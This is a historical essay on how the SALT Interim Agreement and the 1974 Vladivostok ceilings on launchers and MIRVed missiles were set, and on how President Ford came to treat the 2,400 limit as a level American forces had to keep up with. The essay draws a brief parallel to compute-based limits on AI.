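# Treaty ceilings that became targets: Vladivostok, SALT II and numeric limits on AI

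## What strategic arms limits counted, and the freeze of 1972

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), held in two rounds between 1969 and 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed numerical limits on the long-range forces that could carry nuclear warheads to each other's territory. The first round ended in May 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The second round produced a framework at Vladivostok in November 1974 and then the SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified.

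Several of the second-round limits were higher than the forces that one or both sides had at the time. In December 1974, President Gerald Ford announced a cap on the arms race and an obligation to keep American forces up to it (White House, *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States*, 1974). Critics saw such limits as a licence to build, and some saw them as a goal. Defenders answered that both sides would have built more without them. The same dispute has arisen over artificial intelligence, where governments set rules based on amounts of computing power and some researchers propose outright ceilings. Settling it for the 1970s requires knowing what the limits counted and what each side would have built without them.

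### Launchers, warheads and payload

The SALT limits counted delivery vehicles, meaning launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), launchers for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and heavy bombers. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds the missile, not the missile itself. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) defines "intercontinental" as having a range longer than the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union.

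A count of launchers leaves out how many warheads each missile carries. In the late 1960s the United States was developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Some Soviet missiles already had multiple warheads, but these fell in a line and could not strike separate targets. MIRVs added warheads without requiring new silos. The office of Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, prepared the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) for the Moscow summit. The *Notes* estimated that MIRVs would increase the number of warheads on Minuteman, the main American ICBM, from about 1,100 to about 2,100.

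The count also leaves out throw weight, the payload a missile can carry, which limits the number and size of its warheads. American designers had chosen small solid-fuel missiles and Soviet designers large liquid-fuel ones. *SALT Fact Sheet* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974), which two of Kissinger's aides drafted for the press, put the Soviet advantage in missile throw weight at about two to one and judged the two sides about equal once bombers were included. So each side led on some measure. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* quoted the Harvard professor Paul Doty as saying that an American hawk argued from throw weight and a dove from warheads.

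The Pentagon worried about what Soviet throw weight would allow once the Soviet Union had MIRVs. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official history, a couple of hundred large, accurate, MIRVed Soviet missiles could have destroyed the American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. By that measure, the number of launchers on each side mattered little.

The Interim Agreement counted launchers mostly because satellites could see them. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, so each side had to check the other with what the agreement calls "national technical means", a euphemism mainly for reconnaissance satellites. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* traces how far American officials trusted them. The CORONA satellites photographed wide areas, and the GAMBIT satellites took close views of chosen sites. By 1968 analysts were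 confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had started no new ICBM complexes in the past year, because they reasoned that CORONA would have shown any that existed. Under Article V of the agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its own forces.

Payload and warheads were much harder to limit. In October 1969 John Meceda, an Air Force captain who followed the preparations for the talks on behalf of the National Reconnaissance Office (the agency that ran the satellites), noted that the American working group wanted to control throw weight but had not indicated how anyone would verify it. A ban on testing MIRVs was hard to define because a MIRV test releases several objects in space, and so did the American spy satellites, which sent their film back to Earth in capsules. HEXAGON, then in development, would carry four capsules. Colonel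 Lew Allen reported that the office had tried and failed to write a definition that separated MIRV tests from satellite capsule releases.

Verification was only part of the reason the 1972 freeze did not count warheads. The United States proposed limits on testing and deploying MIRVs, and the Soviet side answered with limits on production and deployment, but without the on-site inspection that a production limit would need. The briefing notes that record this exchange also count it as a merit of the final deal that it left the American MIRV programme alone while interrupting Soviet programmes. Washington was ahead in warheads, so it had a reason to be content with limits that excluded them.

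### The Interim Agreement

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those under construction. Neither could convert a launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles. A protocol set the numerical limits on submarines.

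| Missile launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers at the starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,350 |
| SLBM launchers allowed if older launchers go | 710 | 950 |

The limits in the last row allowed more submarine launchers but not more launchers in total, because each additional tube had to replace an older launcher. To reach 710 tubes, the United States would have had to retire 54 old ICBMs, so it would still have had 1,710 launchers.

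The freeze left the Soviet Union some room to add missiles. Time reported while the agreement was in force that the Soviet allowance of 1,618 ICBMs was 91 more than the country then had. The limit "at existing levels" included half-built silos, so it was slightly higher than the number of missiles deployed.

The agreement did not limit MIRVs, bombers or mobile ICBMs, and it allowed both sides to modernise and replace the missiles in their silos. The United States had about 450 B-52s, and the Soviet Union had some 190 heavy bombers. According to the briefing notes, bombers were left out because the two sides disagreed over which weapons the limits should cover. The Soviet Union wanted to count every American aircraft that could reach its territory, including those in Europe, but not its own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The American delegation had wanted to ban mobile ICBMs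 but withdrew the proposal to get the agreement signed, and stated that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

The freeze was meant to last five years while negotiators worked on a fuller agreement. The commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls the accord "a holding action", a complement to the ABM Treaty that would limit competition in offensive arms and buy time.

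Whether the freeze restrained anything depends on the baseline. During the talks Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500, some 200 a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The briefing notes projected that, at eight or nine new boats a year, the Soviet Union would have 80 to 85 modern submarines and more than 1,000 submarine missiles in five years, against the 62 and 950 that the protocol allowed. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next submarine could not arrive before 1978. Against that forecast the agreement looks favourable to the United States, and the notes instructed officials to compare it with the situation the country would face without one.

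According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the defenders' case purposely ignored any comparison with the forces that existed when SALT began. The forecast was also uncertain. According to the briefing notes, "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers" of land-based missiles, but now they could not. If the Soviet ICBM programme was about to stop anyway, the freeze on silos restrained nothing for the moment and was useful only as insurance. Nobody in Washington could rule that out in 1972, and the same uncertainty about Soviet intentions affects every later claim that SALT had prevented a larger build-up.

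### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state who supported large defence budgets and distrusted détente, attacked the deal from the other side. According to the State Department's documentary history, he argued that the agreements froze the United States into a four-to-one disadvantage in missile payload (double the ratio that Lodal and Sonnenfeldt would give in 1974) and authorised the Soviet Union to build submarines until it had overtaken the American fleet. The administration replied that American MIRVs, accuracy and bombers made up for the difference. But the published numbers, 1,710 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union, did not reflect those advantages.

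Rather than try to defeat the agreement, Jackson offered an amendment to the resolution approving it. The amendment asked the President to seek a future treaty whose ceilings on American intercontinental forces would not be "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". In *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control writer Michael Krepon reads this as a trap. Hardly anyone could vote against equality, and once the amendment had passed, Jackson could judge every later agreement by that standard.

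The meaning of equality was less settled than the wording suggests. Krepon collected Jackson's statements from the Senate floor. On 3 August 1972 the senator asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal numbers of launchers, taking throw weight into account. By 7 September he wanted to balance ICBMs, SLBMs and intercontinental bombers. These demands differ because two sides with equal launchers can have very unequal throw weight, and counting bombers would have helped the American total.

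The administration still backed him. A Baltimore Sun editorial that Senator Mike Mansfield had printed in the Congressional Record (1972) described the White House as using its influence to support a proposal to make equality in missile launchers the goal of the next round. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September, according to the roll-call database Voteview, and the House accepted the Senate's version of the resolution by 308 to 4 on 25 September. Nixon signed it on 30 September.

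The amendment was a nonbinding request, but it mattered because the next agreement would be a treaty and would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The Defense Department's history describes Jackson as the key figure in the administration's calculations, and Nixon gave him the unusual privilege of choosing the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks.

Within weeks, officials had to work out how to set equal limits on unequal forces. In the autumn of 1972 the Verification Panel, the interagency committee that Kissinger chaired, considered three levels for a common ceiling on delivery vehicles: 2,200, the size of the American force; 2,500, the size of the Soviet force; and about 1,500, which would have meant deep cuts for both. Kissinger doubted that the Soviet Union would come down to the American number. He thought the Soviet number would be the easiest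 to negotiate, but he was unsure whether Congress would pay for a build-up to reach it. Two years before Vladivostok, he was already treating a higher ceiling as something the United States might have to fill.

### Four places a limit can stand

Judging whether a limit is high or low requires knowing each side's deployed force and its programmed force, which is the force its existing budget plans would produce by a stated year. The headroom is the gap between the limit and the deployed force at the time of agreement.

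Take an invented country with 100 launchers, whose budget plans would give it 160 in ten years.

| Limit | Where it stands | Headroom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Below the current force | −20 | The country must destroy 20 launchers |
| 100 | At the current force | 0 | It may replace launchers but not add any |
| 130 | Above the current force, below the programmed force | 30 | It may add 30 and must give up 30 that it had planned |
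| 180 | Above the programmed force | 80 | It may carry out its whole plan and add 20 more |

Much of the dispute over SALT comes from limits like the 130 in this table. A defender can truthfully call it a cut of 30, measuring from 160, and a critic can truthfully call it a build-up of 30, measuring from 100. If a rival already has 130 launchers and the two countries agree on 130 each, the rival's force is frozen, while the smaller force can grow by 30 and has a reason to do so if its legislators insist on parity. The aggregate limit of 2,400 delivery vehicles agreed at Vladivostok was also above the American force, but it was below the Soviet one.

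Critics of such limits have made two distinct claims. The weaker is that the ceiling worked as permission, making a build-up that a government had already planned look legitimate, even responsible. The stronger is that a side treated the ceiling as a target and built more than it otherwise would have.

Evidence that a limit served as permission would be a programme that began before the limit and continued more or less unchanged, with its supporters now citing the limit in its favour. Officials might cite the agreement in budget hearings, or opponents of a weapon might give up because the treaty allowed it. This could happen even if the final numbers stayed the same.

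Evidence that a ceiling became a target has to show that a government raised its plans after negotiators fixed the number, and for reasons that refer to the number. A government might also keep old launchers past their retirement date so that its total did not fall below the other side's. A force that climbs to the limit and stops there is not enough evidence, because an effective cap produces the same result. In the example, the country had planned 160 launchers, so having 130 under a limit of 130 does not show that the limit became a target. Reaching 180 under a limit of 180 would be much stronger evidence, provided that nothing else, such as a new threat, had changed the country's plans in the meantime.

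The programmed force is only a proxy for what a country would have built without the treaty, because legislatures cut plans. If the invented country's parliament would have paid for only 120 launchers, and the treaty's number persuaded it to pay for 130, then the treaty added ten launchers even though the outcome fell well short of the plan. The ceiling would have become a target through the budget, and only the record of votes and appropriations would show it. Plans can also exist because of the talks. According to the briefing notes, the larger version of Safeguard, the American missile-defence system, tended to win support only as a "bargaining chip". The Soviet programmed force is harder to establish because American claims about it rested on intelligence estimates, and an administration selling an agreement had reason to quote the high end.

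A limit can push growth into whatever it leaves out, which is a different effect from a ceiling that pulls its own count upward. Jackson warned in 1972 that the agreements would lead to "an accelerated technological arms race", and the Defense Department's history makes a similar criticism of both rounds of SALT: with launchers capped and MIRVs unrestricted, competition moved into warheads and accuracy. This is a real drawback of counting launchers, and it occurred even where the limit left no room for more of them. In 1972, American ICBM launchers were frozen at 1,054 while Minuteman warheads were on their way to doubling.

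## How the Vladivostok numbers were set in 1974

By the summer of 1974 the talks on a treaty to replace the Interim Agreement had stalled. Kissinger, now Secretary of State as well as national security adviser, had to explain the deadlock to Ford, who took office that August. *Meeting of the National Security Council* (Kissinger, 1974), a briefing paper for 14 September, described much the same impasse as in 1972, with the Soviet Union unwilling to go below 2,500 delivery vehicles and the United States without a programme for going above 2,200. The Soviet side also wanted extra launchers to make up for the American "forward-based systems", the negotiators' term for aircraft within reach of Soviet territory.

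### Trading launchers for MIRVs

The Soviet Union led in launchers and the United States in MIRVs, so American negotiators had sought a deal that would let the Soviet Union keep its larger total for a few more years and give the United States the right to more MIRVed missiles. In March 1974 Brezhnev offered 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. The United States refused, because its own programme would have had to stop almost at once while the Soviet Union, which had not yet deployed any MIRVed missiles, built up to nearly the same number. In June Nixon offered 1,150 and 700. Brezhnev refused, because the United States already planned to have 1,150 in 1979 and the offer would not have limited its programme.

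A limit on MIRVed missiles had become easier to check since 1972. The Soviet Union had to rebuild its silos before it could install the new missiles, and American intelligence could photograph the work, which took about a year. Kissinger told Ford that this was why he trusted his own proposals. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, was less sure. He said on 18 October that even with strict rules on silo work, there might be 1,100 MIRVed missiles when the count was 1,000.

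After the June failure the two governments decided to seek a ten-year agreement, running to the end of 1985. Kissinger argued that a five-year limit would either cut into programmes already under way or ratify them. A longer limit also suited the American schedule, since the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber would not be deployed in large numbers until the 1980s.

### Rights without a programme

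According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1974) for 7 October, Kissinger gave Ford the American force by type: 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 496 MIRVed Poseidon submarine missiles, 160 older Polaris submarine missiles and 250 B-52 bombers. The United States was also keeping about 50 older ICBMs and 200 older B-52s until it had an agreement, although it would have preferred to retire them immediately to save money. So before any number had been agreed, the United States was already keeping about 250 more delivery vehicles than it wanted because of the talks.

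Kissinger expected the United States to have about 2,000 missiles and bombers once Trident and the B-1 were in service: 1,000 Minutemen, 740 submarine missiles and 240 bombers. A limit of 2,000 would therefore cut nothing the United States planned to have. He estimated that the Soviet Union planned to have about 2,500: 1,400 ICBMs, 950 submarine missiles and 150 bombers.

James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, wanted equal totals regardless of what forces were planned. He said unequal numbers would violate the Jackson amendment and be hard to justify to Congress or the public. He conceded that Congress might not pay for the extra launchers but thought the United States should have the right to them. Ford asked what use such rights were without a programme or money to exercise them. Schlesinger answered that the treaty would last eleven years, and a future government should not be bound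 to unequal totals.

Schlesinger also explained how the United States could fill a high limit cheaply. It could reach 2,600 delivery vehicles for about a billion dollars a year by keeping its B-52s and Polaris missiles alongside the new Tridents and B-1s, with no other new weapons. In September Kissinger had called equal totals at the Soviet level "paper rights", which the United States would have to bargain for and might never use.

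Ford doubted that equal launcher totals mattered most. He said several times that he would gladly defend a treaty that gave the Soviet Union 200 more launchers and the United States 300 more MIRVed missiles, because warheads on targets mattered more than silos. Schlesinger and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that another 300 MIRVed missiles added little beyond the first 600 or 700. Kissinger pointed out that, by the same reasoning, 200 extra launchers could do little harm.

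Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had the more basic objection that an agreement merely ratifying the two sides' programmes would reward the Soviet military for its buildup. He wanted numbers low enough to change both sides' plans.

### The four options of October

Eleven days later, Kissinger (1974) reduced the possibilities to four in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, his paper for the 18 October session.

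| Option | Delivery vehicles at first | Delivery vehicles by 1985 | MIRVed missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Equal totals | 2,500 each | 2,000 each | No limit |
| B. Equal totals and equal throw weight | 2,500 each | 2,000 each | Limited by payload: 4 million pounds each |
| C. Balanced advantages | US 2,250, Soviet Union 2,500 | US 2,000, Soviet Union 2,200 | US 1,300, Soviet Union 1,050 |
| D. Equal rights | Existing totals | Each side chooses 2,000 or 2,200 | 1,300 with the lower total, 1,050 with the higher |

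Kissinger thought that Option A could "hardly be called arms control", because each side could put MIRVs on every missile it kept. Option B offered the most stability, since it would have forced the Soviet Union to give up its heavy missiles and adopt a force more like the American one. It would also have left the American programmes almost untouched, and he expected Moscow to reject it outright. Option C matched what both governments already intended to build. Kissinger told Ford that 1,300 MIRVed missiles "would accommodate our present program".

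He had an argument for accepting unequal totals. Without a treaty, the United States would choose fewer but better weapons, so rejecting the disparity meant refusing to agree to what the country would do anyway. Schlesinger still preferred totals that looked equal. He said that under Option D he would advise Ford to take the higher total of 2,200 and the lower MIRV limit, even though the United States would have to slow its MIRV programme to match. He was willing to give up some of the more capable missiles to have as many launchers as the Soviet Union.

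Iklé suggested going 200 lower, to 2,000 for the Soviet Union and 1,800 for the United States, and raising the numbers later if Moscow refused. Nobody discussed this at length. Like his proposal, all four options would have limited each side to 2,200 or fewer by 1985.

### Moscow and Vladivostok

Kissinger went to Moscow in late October. In a report from the trip, filed with the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he speculated that Brezhnev might be waiting for the American elections before committing himself. Most of the rest of this account comes from what Kissinger told his colleagues on 2 December, as recorded in the minutes of the National Security Council (1974). He was describing his own success and may have exaggerated the drama, but the offers he reported are specific.

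Ford had told Kissinger to seek equal totals, as the Joint Chiefs wanted, along with some limits on MIRVs. After two days of argument, Kissinger took Brezhnev aside and told him that the United States would increase its forces if there was no agreement. Brezhnev consulted the Politburo and proposed equal totals for 1985 and unequal ones until then, with the United States held to 2,200. He also wanted to limit the United States to ten Trident submarines and the Soviet Union to ten of their Soviet counterpart.

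Before the summit, Ford decided that he would accept a larger Soviet total until 1983 if the United States could have more MIRVed missiles and there were a sublimit on heavy missiles with MIRVs. He and Kissinger hoped for better. According to a memorandum of conversation at the Ford Library, Kissinger suggested they might announce at Vladivostok that they intended to agree on equal totals and equal numbers of MIRVed missiles. He warned that equal totals alone would let the Soviet Union put MIRVs on everything. He was already discussing what it would take for the United States to reach 2,400.

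Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November. The first session lasted six hours, and Brezhnev cancelled a state dinner to continue it. He began by insisting that the American total should include British and French submarines. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* lists General Mikhail Kozlov of the Soviet General Staff among those present. Two generals sat behind Brezhnev and, according to Kissinger, produced a piece of paper every time he moved. To avoid this, Brezhnev continued in a smaller meeting without them.

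Both sides made concessions. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in the smaller meeting Ford offered to count ballistic missiles carried by aircraft. These had worried the Soviet side because the United States could put missiles on large planes. The final rule covered those with a range above 600 kilometres. Brezhnev dropped his demand for compensation for forward-based systems and for the British and French forces. He also accepted equal totals from the start of the agreement, though Ford had been ready to settle for less.

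The Americans proposed that no more than 200 heavy missiles could carry MIRVs, but they failed to get this sublimit. The Soviet side replied that it was not planning more than that, but its generals would not give up the right. Like Schlesinger in October, they cared more about keeping a right than about what was planned. Kissinger thought the generals were being foolish, since Moscow would have to count every new SS-18 as MIRVed, whatever it carried, or else keep the older SS-9 in service.

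The two leaders settled on 2,400 delivery vehicles and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side. The joint statement in Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* (1974) committed them to begin talks by 1980–81 on further limits and possible reductions, and sent the negotiators back to Geneva in January 1975 to work out a treaty. The two governments recorded the figures separately in an exchange of aide-mémoires, diplomatic notes in which each side writes down its understanding of what was agreed. A later American account in the Reagan Library attributes the failure to complete this framework under Ford to disputes over the Soviet Backfire bomber and American cruise missiles.

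Setting equal limits for both sides raised the numbers, including the ceiling on the Soviet MIRVed missiles that worried the Pentagon most. Option C, which balanced one side's advantages against the other's, would have allowed the Soviet Union at most 1,050 MIRVed missiles. The agreement allowed it 1,320, while the American allowance rose only from 1,300 to 1,320. The totals for both sides were 200 to 400 above every option that Ford had seen for 1985.

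### The limits against forces and plans

Three weeks after the summit, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt prepared a fact sheet comparing the limits with each side's forces. They put the American force at 2,300 delivery vehicles, somewhat higher than the figures Kissinger had used in the autumn, and the Soviet force at 2,500. In their covering memorandum, they wrote that the Pentagon's five-year plan would give the United States 1,450 MIRVed missiles by fiscal year 1983: 600 Minuteman III, 480 Poseidon, 216 Trident and 154 of the MX, a larger ICBM then in development.

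Neither of them gave the number of MIRVed missiles already deployed. The United States probably had no more than about 1,050. Kissinger had counted 496 Poseidons in October, and the programme he described that month included 550 MIRVed Minutemen, some of which may not yet have been in their silos. The Soviet Union had none in September, when Colby expected the first of its new missiles to be ready for deployment within six months.

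| Force | Deployed, late 1974 | Limit | Headroom | Programmed force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US delivery vehicles | about 2,300 | 2,400 | 100 | about 2,000 in the 1980s |
| Soviet delivery vehicles | about 2,500 | 2,400 | −100 | about 2,500 |
| US MIRVed missiles | about 1,050 at most | 1,320 | at least 270 | 1,450 by fiscal 1983 |
| Soviet MIRVed missiles | none in September | 1,320 | about 1,320 | about 1,000 by 1980, more later |

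The aggregate limit was below the Soviet force, so the Soviet Union had to destroy about 100 launchers. The same limit was above both the existing and planned US forces, the most permissive of the four possible positions. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt acknowledged that there was "essentially no constraint" on the delivery vehicles that the United States planned to deploy, but added that it would have to retire several hundred as new weapons arrived. Adding 240 Trident missiles and 240 B-1s to the existing 2,300 delivery vehicles would indeed give 2,780, which is 380 over the limit. But the vehicles to be retired were largely old bombers and Polaris missiles that Kissinger had told Ford the government meant to retire anyway.

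Of the two Vladivostok ceilings, only the MIRV limit was higher than both sides' deployed forces, and it was well above them. On the fact sheet's figures, it cut the American plan by 130 missiles, or about 10 per cent.

That cut depends on which plan one uses. The programme Kissinger described in October came to 1,286 missiles (736 submarine missiles and 550 Minutemen), 34 below the limit of 1,320. In December the programme was 1,450. Most of the difference of 164 is the MX, which Schlesinger had presented in September as research that could lead to deployment if the United States needed it. Kissinger had told Ford on 7 October that there was "no formal program for the 1980s". The limit therefore removed some missiles if the MX was a firm plan, but roughly matched the existing programme if the MX was still an option.

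The change between October and December is not good evidence that the limit became a target. The larger programme exceeded the limit, so it cannot have come from an effort to reach 1,320. The two figures also have different purposes and perhaps different end dates. They do show how easily an administration can report a reduction by measuring it from the more ambitious version of its plans. If anything, the programme influenced the limit in late 1974, because the October options had set the American allowance at a level that fitted what the Pentagon was building.

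### The Soviet force without a treaty

The administration defended the numbers mainly by arguing that the Soviet Union would otherwise have exceeded them. Colby had shown Ford two projections in September. In one, Moscow expected the Interim Agreement to lapse in 1977, pursued every attractive weapon and deployed at its fastest past rate. These assumptions made it close to a worst case. In the other, which Colby called the best estimate, Moscow kept to the 1972 launcher limits indefinitely while modernising its missiles. Evidence from the missile fields suggested that the Soviet Union could have about 1,000 MIRVed missiles by around 1980, some of them on submarines. Brezhnev had asked for the same number in March.

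The October options paper projected that in the longer term the Soviet Union would have 2,600 delivery vehicles and, without an agreement, up to 1,800 MIRVed missiles. The Vladivostok limits were 200 delivery vehicles and 480 MIRVed missiles below those projections. But the MIRV limit was still 320 above the 1,000 MIRVed missiles that the Soviet Union seemed to have in hand.

On 7 October Carl Duckett of the CIA said that the Soviet Union was putting a missile without MIRVs into 420 of its rebuilt silos, which left 610 for the new MIRVed types. He said those 610 were all the agency knew for certain the Soviet Union wanted. Kissinger inferred that the real plan was larger, because Moscow would have been crazy to refuse 700 in June if it had not wanted more. Schlesinger, who had just spent an hour rejecting unequal totals himself, replied that perhaps the Soviet leaders were crazy, but added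 more plausibly that they might have refused because 700 against 1,150 looked unequal.

After the summit Ford studied the intelligence estimates and found that even the minimum was higher than the agreed limit. Colby told him on 2 December that the same was true of MIRVs. When Ford asked how much of this he could release, Colby warned that many of the projections were "judgmental" and might be open to attack. Kissinger proposed safer wording, saying the President could state flatly that the limits were below what the Soviet Union *could* have done without an agreement.

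The Soviet Union could almost certainly have gone above 2,400. It had dug as many as 265 silos in a single year, and once the Interim Agreement lapsed it could have dug new ones for its new missiles and kept the old missiles where they were. But the defence of the limits depended on the claim that it would have done so, and the officials in the room had only estimates to support that. The fact sheet described the agreement as holding Soviet forces to "substantially lower numbers" than recent intelligence had anticipated, without mentioning how uncertain the intelligence was.

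The estimates may still have been right. The Soviet Union was testing four new ICBMs at once and had refused every MIRV limit below 1,000, so Colby had more evidence than anyone who expected it to stop at its existing level. Caution about the estimates matters mostly for judging how much Vladivostok achieved. If they were right, it can be credited with preventing the deployment of several hundred MIRVed missiles, but the 610 silos alone don't show that it prevented any.

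### Whether a lower number was possible

Ford told the Council on 2 December that he would have liked 1,700 or 2,000, "but these were negotiations". Kissinger insisted that Brezhnev would not have agreed to anything below 2,400. He argued that the United States had no larger programme to trade away, and that the Soviet leaders would have had no reason to settle once they saw what Congress was doing to the defence budget. For MIRVs, he said, the only way to get a lower limit was "a big program of our own". If Washington had held out for 2,100, he said, it would have ended up with no programmes and no agreement.

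He had already given Ford this explanation on 7 October, when he said that deep Soviet cuts would require a stalled negotiation and a large American build-up, so that Moscow could see American forces growing instead of hearing threats about it. By this reasoning, the United States had to build a larger force to get a low ceiling, and even then the Soviets might not give in. Ford doubted that Congress would pay for the build-up.

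Kissinger's claim about 2,400 is weaker. In the same October meeting, he thought 2,200 to 2,300 might be achievable without such a confrontation, and Schlesinger guessed that the Soviet Union might come down to 2,300 or 2,400. Both men therefore considered 2,300 possible a few weeks before the summit. It is hard to know whether Brezhnev would have accepted it. He gave up his claims about forward-based and allied forces in the same bargain and may have insisted on a higher total in exchange.

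Kissinger asked the Council, "What difference does it make whether the ceiling was 2400 or 2200", arguing that either side could destroy the other at any such level. Schlesinger asked him not to make that argument in public, because the Pentagon was trying to get its budget passed.

Kissinger's remark was reasonable as a statement about destruction, but less so for a government that had promised the Senate equal forces. A ceiling of 2,200 would have required the United States to retire about 100 of its 2,300 delivery vehicles, most likely old bombers and missiles it wanted to scrap anyway. Under the 2,400 ceiling it had just agreed to, it had 100 fewer vehicles than allowed, and would have about 400 fewer after its planned retirements.

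## How a limit became a budget goal, 1974–1976

In late 1974 the Vladivostok ceiling left the United States room for 100 to 250 more delivery vehicles, depending on who counted the existing force. Planned retirements would increase that room to about 400. On 2 December 1974, eight days after the summit, Ford told his advisers in the morning and reporters in the evening that American forces had to keep up with the ceiling. He could instead have treated the unused room as a saving.

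### The Council and the press conference

At the National Security Council meeting, Ford was pleased with the agreement but annoyed by that morning's Wall Street Journal editorial, "Whose Triumph?". He told everyone in the room to defend the accord in public and to bring any doubts to him. According to the minutes, Ford said that after setting a cap, "we have to fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level". Kissinger agreed. If Congress refused to pay for this, he said, it would be "buying perceived inferiority", and the administration could reuse all the arguments it had made for the defence programme before the summit.

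Kissinger also had a diplomatic reason. The two governments still had to turn the framework into a treaty, and he thought the Soviet leaders could find many ways to delay it if they believed the United States had no chance of reaching the agreed levels. He therefore wanted at least the budget Schlesinger had requested and opposed any cut inside the executive branch. He also said the agreement would be hard for Brezhnev, who would have to take weapons away from somebody, while "the levels permit us to go up".

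Ford then turned to the budget. He understood that Schlesinger wanted about $95 billion for the next fiscal year and that the White House's Office of Management and Budget wanted about $93 billion. He said he would discuss with Schlesinger, Kissinger and General Brown both the substance of the request and the "question of perceptions related to the agreement". Ford had connected the budget gap with the agreement, but Schlesinger did not mention the ceiling. He gave his exact figure as $94.6 billion in outlays (money spent within the year) and explained it by inflation, which had left the Pentagon short of funds for buying weapons.

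That evening Ford gave the press the figures of 2,400 and 1,320. The first questioner said the pact permitted the nuclear build-up and asked how many billions it would cost. According to the White House transcript, Ford corrected her, saying, "This does not permit an agreed build-up." He said the accord capped future build-ups and reduced part of the present one. He added that equality was the keystone of the programme and that maintaining it would take adequate military spending.

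Another reporter asked whether the country would therefore spend less on defence. Ford said no, and spoke of an obligation to keep American forces up to the two limits. The next reporter noted that the United States had not yet reached the ceiling and asked whether Ford meant to stay below it or try to reach it. Ford said he would stay below it, as the agreement required, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling". He said his budget would keep strategic forces "either up to or aimed at that objective".

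Both figures that Ford announced were maximums and did not oblige either country to have any weapons. He gave equality as the reason for spending, so the obligation he had in mind was apparently a political one, owed to Congress and the public. A reporter put the annual cost of strategic forces at $18 billion and asked how long it would continue. Ford accepted the figure as roughly right and said the spending would continue until the two countries negotiated a reduction below the limits.

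His description of the accord as a cap was accurate for the Soviet total, which had to fall, and for American MIRVed missiles when measured against the Pentagon's plan for 1,450. The questioner was closer to the truth about American delivery vehicles, since the limit was above both the existing force and the planned one. Kissinger had said much the same in private that morning.

### What keeping up would have required

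A few weeks earlier Kissinger had advised Ford that the United States did not need a force anywhere near 2,400. After his October trip to Moscow he wrote in a memorandum that the American programme came to 1,976 launchers, and that reaching even 2,200 would mean keeping obsolete weapons or buying new ones, both of which he considered expensive and unnecessary. According to the Department of Defense history, which quotes the memorandum, he still advised Ford to press for equal numbers because an unequal total might provoke a political reaction. Brezhnev was willing to grant the right to 2,400 in 1985 but expected the Americans to agree not to use it. The terms Ford announced in December included no such promise.

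Leon Sloss, a State Department official on a fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, worked out what an American force that filled the Vladivostok ceiling might look like. His assessment in *SALT Two* is catalogued as Sloss (1978), but he wrote it while the debate over Vladivostok was still taking shape. He counted 2,147 existing delivery vehicles, about 150 fewer than the administration's fact sheet listed, and so estimated that there was room for about 250 more under the ceiling. Comparing his figures with Kissinger's programme shows how far a full force would have exceeded the planned one.

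| American delivery vehicles | Sloss's count for 1975 | Kissinger's programme | A full force in 1986 (Sloss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Polaris and Poseidon missiles | 656 | 496 | 656 |
| Trident missiles | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Heavy bombers | 437 | 240 | 504 |
| Total | 2,147 | 1,976 | 2,400 |

To reach the ceiling, the United States would have needed 424 more delivery vehicles than Kissinger expected it to have. According to Sloss, these would be the 160 old Polaris missiles and 264 bombers, which would mean keeping about 250 B-52s in service alongside the new B-1s. Schlesinger had told Ford in October that keeping old weapons would be cheap. The ceiling on MIRVed missiles created no such gap, because the existing programme of Minuteman, Poseidon and Trident already came close to 1,320.

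Kissinger had called a force of 2,200 unnecessary before the two governments agreed on 2,400. By 2 December he was warning that Congress would leave the United States inferior if it did not keep forces up to the agreed level. This is good evidence that the number changed the argument, but weaker evidence that anyone meant to reach the full 2,400. Kissinger may only have wanted Congress to pay for the programmes already before it, and Ford's phrase "aimed at" left Ford plenty of latitude.

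The administration never quite settled which of these it meant. At a news conference on 7 December, Kissinger said the agreement would not make the United States spend more than it had already planned (Department of State, 1974). A reporter replied that Schlesinger had indicated the opposite the day before. Kissinger answered that Schlesinger might have meant spending above the present level, not above the plan. That distinction works for MIRVed missiles, where the plan already exceeded the limit, but not for delivery vehicles, where a government would struggle both to keep Kissinger's promise of no extra spending and to meet Ford's obligation to keep its forces up to 2,400.

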